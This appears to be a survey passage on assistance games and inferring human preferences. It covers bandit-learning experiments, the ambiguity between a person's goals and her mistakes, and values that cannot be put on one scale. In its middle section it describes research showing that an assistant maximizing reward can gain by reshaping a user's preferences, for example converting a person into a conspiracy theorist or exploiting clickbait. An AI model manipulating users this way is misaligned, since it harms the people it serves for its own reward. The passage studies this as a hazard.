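People who learn poorly on their own can be easier to help than people who learn well. In a simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, a player stays with a slot machine after a win and switches to another at random after a loss. A person who plays this way alone never settles on the best machine, because even the best one sometimes loses. But a robot helping her can infer from each machine she asks for whether the last pull won, so it can do everything that a player who saw the payouts could do.

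Chan and colleagues trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds with four machines. The table shows how many more wins each learner had with help than alone. The columns differ in what the robot assumed about the learner.

| How the person chooses | The truth | That she already knows the best machine | That she follows the first strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best machine so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
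| win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| each machine as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| machines that could still turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

With the robot's help, the win-stay-lose-shift player got only 3.5 fewer wins than always playing the best machine would give, compared with 3.2 fewer for the best unassisted learner. Across 12 strategies, the person and robot together lost less when the person's first five requests carried more information about which machine was best (a correlation of −0.82). The nearly optimal learner had nothing to gain from help, and the small loss in her case came from imperfect training of the robot.

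To pick the best of 16 machines 90% of the time, a robot needs at least 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 bits of information from the person's requests, whatever method it uses.

Win-stay-lose-shift also benefits from the robot's ability to overrule a bad request, which means that asking for a bad machine does no harm. When Chan and colleagues let the person's choices take effect directly, the strategy became less attractive. In one of these versions, the robot could either pull a machine itself or let the person choose. It learned to try all the machines first so that she could form an opinion, then watch what she chose, and finally pull the machine she seemed to like best. A robot that assumed she already knew her preferences skipped the first stage.

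These results suggest that assistance games don't have to assume that people know their own reward. Without that assumption, the hidden state has to include the person's beliefs as well as θ, which makes planning harder. The designer also needs a model of how she learns, and the table shows that help based on a wrong model can be worse than no help. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) simplifies the robot's task by letting it observe which kind of reward occurred, so it only has to learn how much she values each kind. Chan and colleagues used simple simulated learners, so it is unknown how well the method would work with people.

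### Preferences that the assistant can change

In the bandit game, the person's opinions change but her underlying tastes do not. In the standard assistance game, θ is also fixed, and an assistant that relies on this can misread someone whose tastes change. Suppose that people who like spicy food order it 90% of the time and people who don't like it order it 10% of the time. A woman orders mild dishes 20 times in a row and then comes to like spicy food. The assistant needs 20 spicy orders to return to even odds. After the 21st, it is 90% sure that she has liked spicy food all along.

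The problem is harder when the assistant can influence what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP so that θ can change from step to step, partly because of what the assistant does.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates the idea at first, so the first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. An assistant that maximizes the total reward Bob experiences will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

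Asking which Bob the assistant should serve does not settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers and found a flaw in each.

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| the person's at each moment | the assistant gains by making her easier to please |
| those she ends up with | the same, even if the assistant plans only one step ahead |
| those she starts with | she can't change her mind, and may end up miserable |
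| those she would have had without the assistant | the assistant can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
| hers at each moment, but the assistant may not affect how they develop | the assistant may do almost nothing |
| her current ones, looking only one step ahead | clickbait pays, and the assistant is less capable |
| one set that the designers consider correct | somebody has to choose it |
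| all that she might come to have, so that no action is worse than doing nothing by any of them | often only doing nothing qualifies |

The third answer is the closest to reward learning in two phases, and the philosopher Derek Parfit's work supplies a counterexample. In the example, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then value each step at −10.

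We can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is good. Suppose Bob hates his first run (−100) and then comes to love running (+100 each time). The arithmetic is the same as for the conspiracy theories, but most people would be glad that somebody got him started. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can't avoid judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

One argument for assistance games is that an assistant can't plan to convince itself that Alice wants cherry pie. The argument is weaker if the assistant can change her tastes, because it may then gain by making her want whichever pie is easiest to bake. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a related problem in language models, which training aligns with a snapshot of preferences while users and the world keep changing.

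The best reply comes from Carroll and colleagues themselves. People also change one another's preferences, and they generally manage to help in acceptable ways without a theory of whose wishes count. Assistants might learn to do the same. This is a reason for optimism about practice, but accepting it means giving up on defining one optimal policy, which an assistance game is supposed to provide.

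### Telling a goal from a mistake

An assistant needs to know how a person's wants lead to her actions, including her mistakes. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a computer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in any situation. The "easy" problem is to work out, even approximately, what she wants, and he thought it was wide open.

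Christiano argued that a machine that predicts a person perfectly can only imitate her. To do better than she does, it has to know which of her actions are mistakes. What it does differently therefore depends on its model of her errors, which better predictions don't supply. Christiano accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

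Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour, including mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R). They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

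For example, a woman orders soup in the canteen from Monday to Thursday and cake on Friday. Each of these explanations predicts her orders perfectly:

- She prefers soup but gives in to temptation on Fridays, so a helpful assistant might steer her towards soup.
- She wants exactly what she orders each day, so the assistant should bring her cake on Friday.
- She wants nothing in particular and orders out of habit, so it doesn't matter what the assistant does.
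- She always orders what she likes least, so the assistant should keep her away from soup until Friday and from cake on Friday.

More observations won't help, because all four explanations make the same prediction for every order. The Boltzmann rule has the same ambiguity. If soup is worth 2 and cake 1, a person with β = 3 chooses soup 95% of the time. A person with β = −3, for whom soup is worth −2 and cake −1, does the same. Designers rule out the second person by assuming that β is not negative, which they cannot infer from her choices.

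When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. They showed that in any reasonable programming language, explanations like the last three are about as simple as any that fit. Reversing both the goal and the planner, for instance, takes only a few extra symbols. They also argued, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated, because it has to describe human biases in detail, down to why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

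The result does not rule out assistance, because every assistance game combines behaviour with a model of the human, which supplies the missing assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they define what counts as a mistake. They add that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about each other's goals and errors.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest one such assumption, called resource rationality. On this view, many biases are sensible ways to use limited time and attention. A robot could then treat a quick choice as weaker evidence than one the person thought over. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, takes a similar approach. Because it models a person as planning a little, acting and then planning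 again, its method can infer goals even from plans that fail. Armstrong and Mindermann had already judged resource rationality extremely difficult to apply in practice.

Another reply is to infer the biases along with the goal. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) built an assistant that suggests actions and learns from which ones a person takes. In one test, it helped simulated tourists choose among 100 sights for a day trip. About half the tourists had an anchoring bias and refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route.

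Suppose the assistant suggests a museum 800 metres away and the tourist refuses. Before the refusal, it assigned a 50% probability to her liking museums, and it assumed that an unbiased tourist would accept 90% of the time if she liked them and 10% if she didn't. An assistant that ignores the bias lowers the probability to 10%. One that assigns a 50% chance to bias lowers it only to 37%, and it can learn more by suggesting a museum nearby.

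De Peuter and Kaski found that, after more than 11 interactions with a tourist, their assistant did better than versions that assumed every tourist was biased or that none was. In a second test, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about demand. They earned an average of 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. A machine that was given the true reward function and did the job itself earned 187.6.

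The method works because its designers list the possible biases in advance, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary. The simulated people followed the model that the assistant used, and De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when that model is wrong. But the assistant mostly gives advice, which a person can ignore if it is bad.

Designers can also learn the human model from data, as in the Minecraft game. The researchers gave the recorded players specific houses to build, which avoids the ambiguity because any block that didn't match the plan was a mistake. This approach assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake when they pursue their own goals, which nobody can check in the same way.

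### Values that don't fit on one scale

The remaining assumption is that a reward function can represent what a person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make three objections. One is that a reward usually depends on the current state and action, while people also care about the past. For example, whether it is all right to eat the last slice of pie may depend on whether Alice promised it to Bob yesterday. Designers can solve this by including the promise in the state, but only if they anticipate that it matters.

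A more serious objection is that people can't always compare their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure one without political freedom. Someone may prefer neither country and yet not consider them equally good. If they were equally good, a £100 discount on the flight to one of them would decide the choice, but for most people it wouldn't. No assignment of numbers can represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An assistant that sees the person hesitate may conclude that the two countries are worth the same to them and book the cheaper flight.

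Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deepest objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or beauty. A reward function may record that someone prefers one film to another but not why, so it may be a poor predictor of what she would want in a new situation. They propose modelling a decision in three steps. The person judges the options by each of her values, weighs those judgements against each other where she can, and then decides.

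They also argue that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate, and not simply maximize its user's preferences. On this view, raters who compare a chatbot's answers are judging whether the answers meet such standards, not reporting what they themselves want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly proposes that standards suited to an assistant's role may sometimes override preferences.

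The best defence of reward functions is that they are compact and good enough for many jobs. A list of every comparison a person would make would be enormous and of little use for predicting new choices. More general utility functions are hard to infer because they can fit almost any behaviour. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, for example, their choices fit a function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, such as finishing a house from a blueprint or baking a pie.

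For wider tasks, they point to alternatives that keep some of this structure, such as a separate score for each value or a range instead of a single number. When the ranges for two countries overlap, an assistant could leave the choice to the person. Much of an assistance game would stay the same, including the hidden goal and the assistant that learns while it helps. The off-switch theorem would need a new proof, because the existing one compares a plan's value with zero and assumes that one of them is always at least as good as the other.
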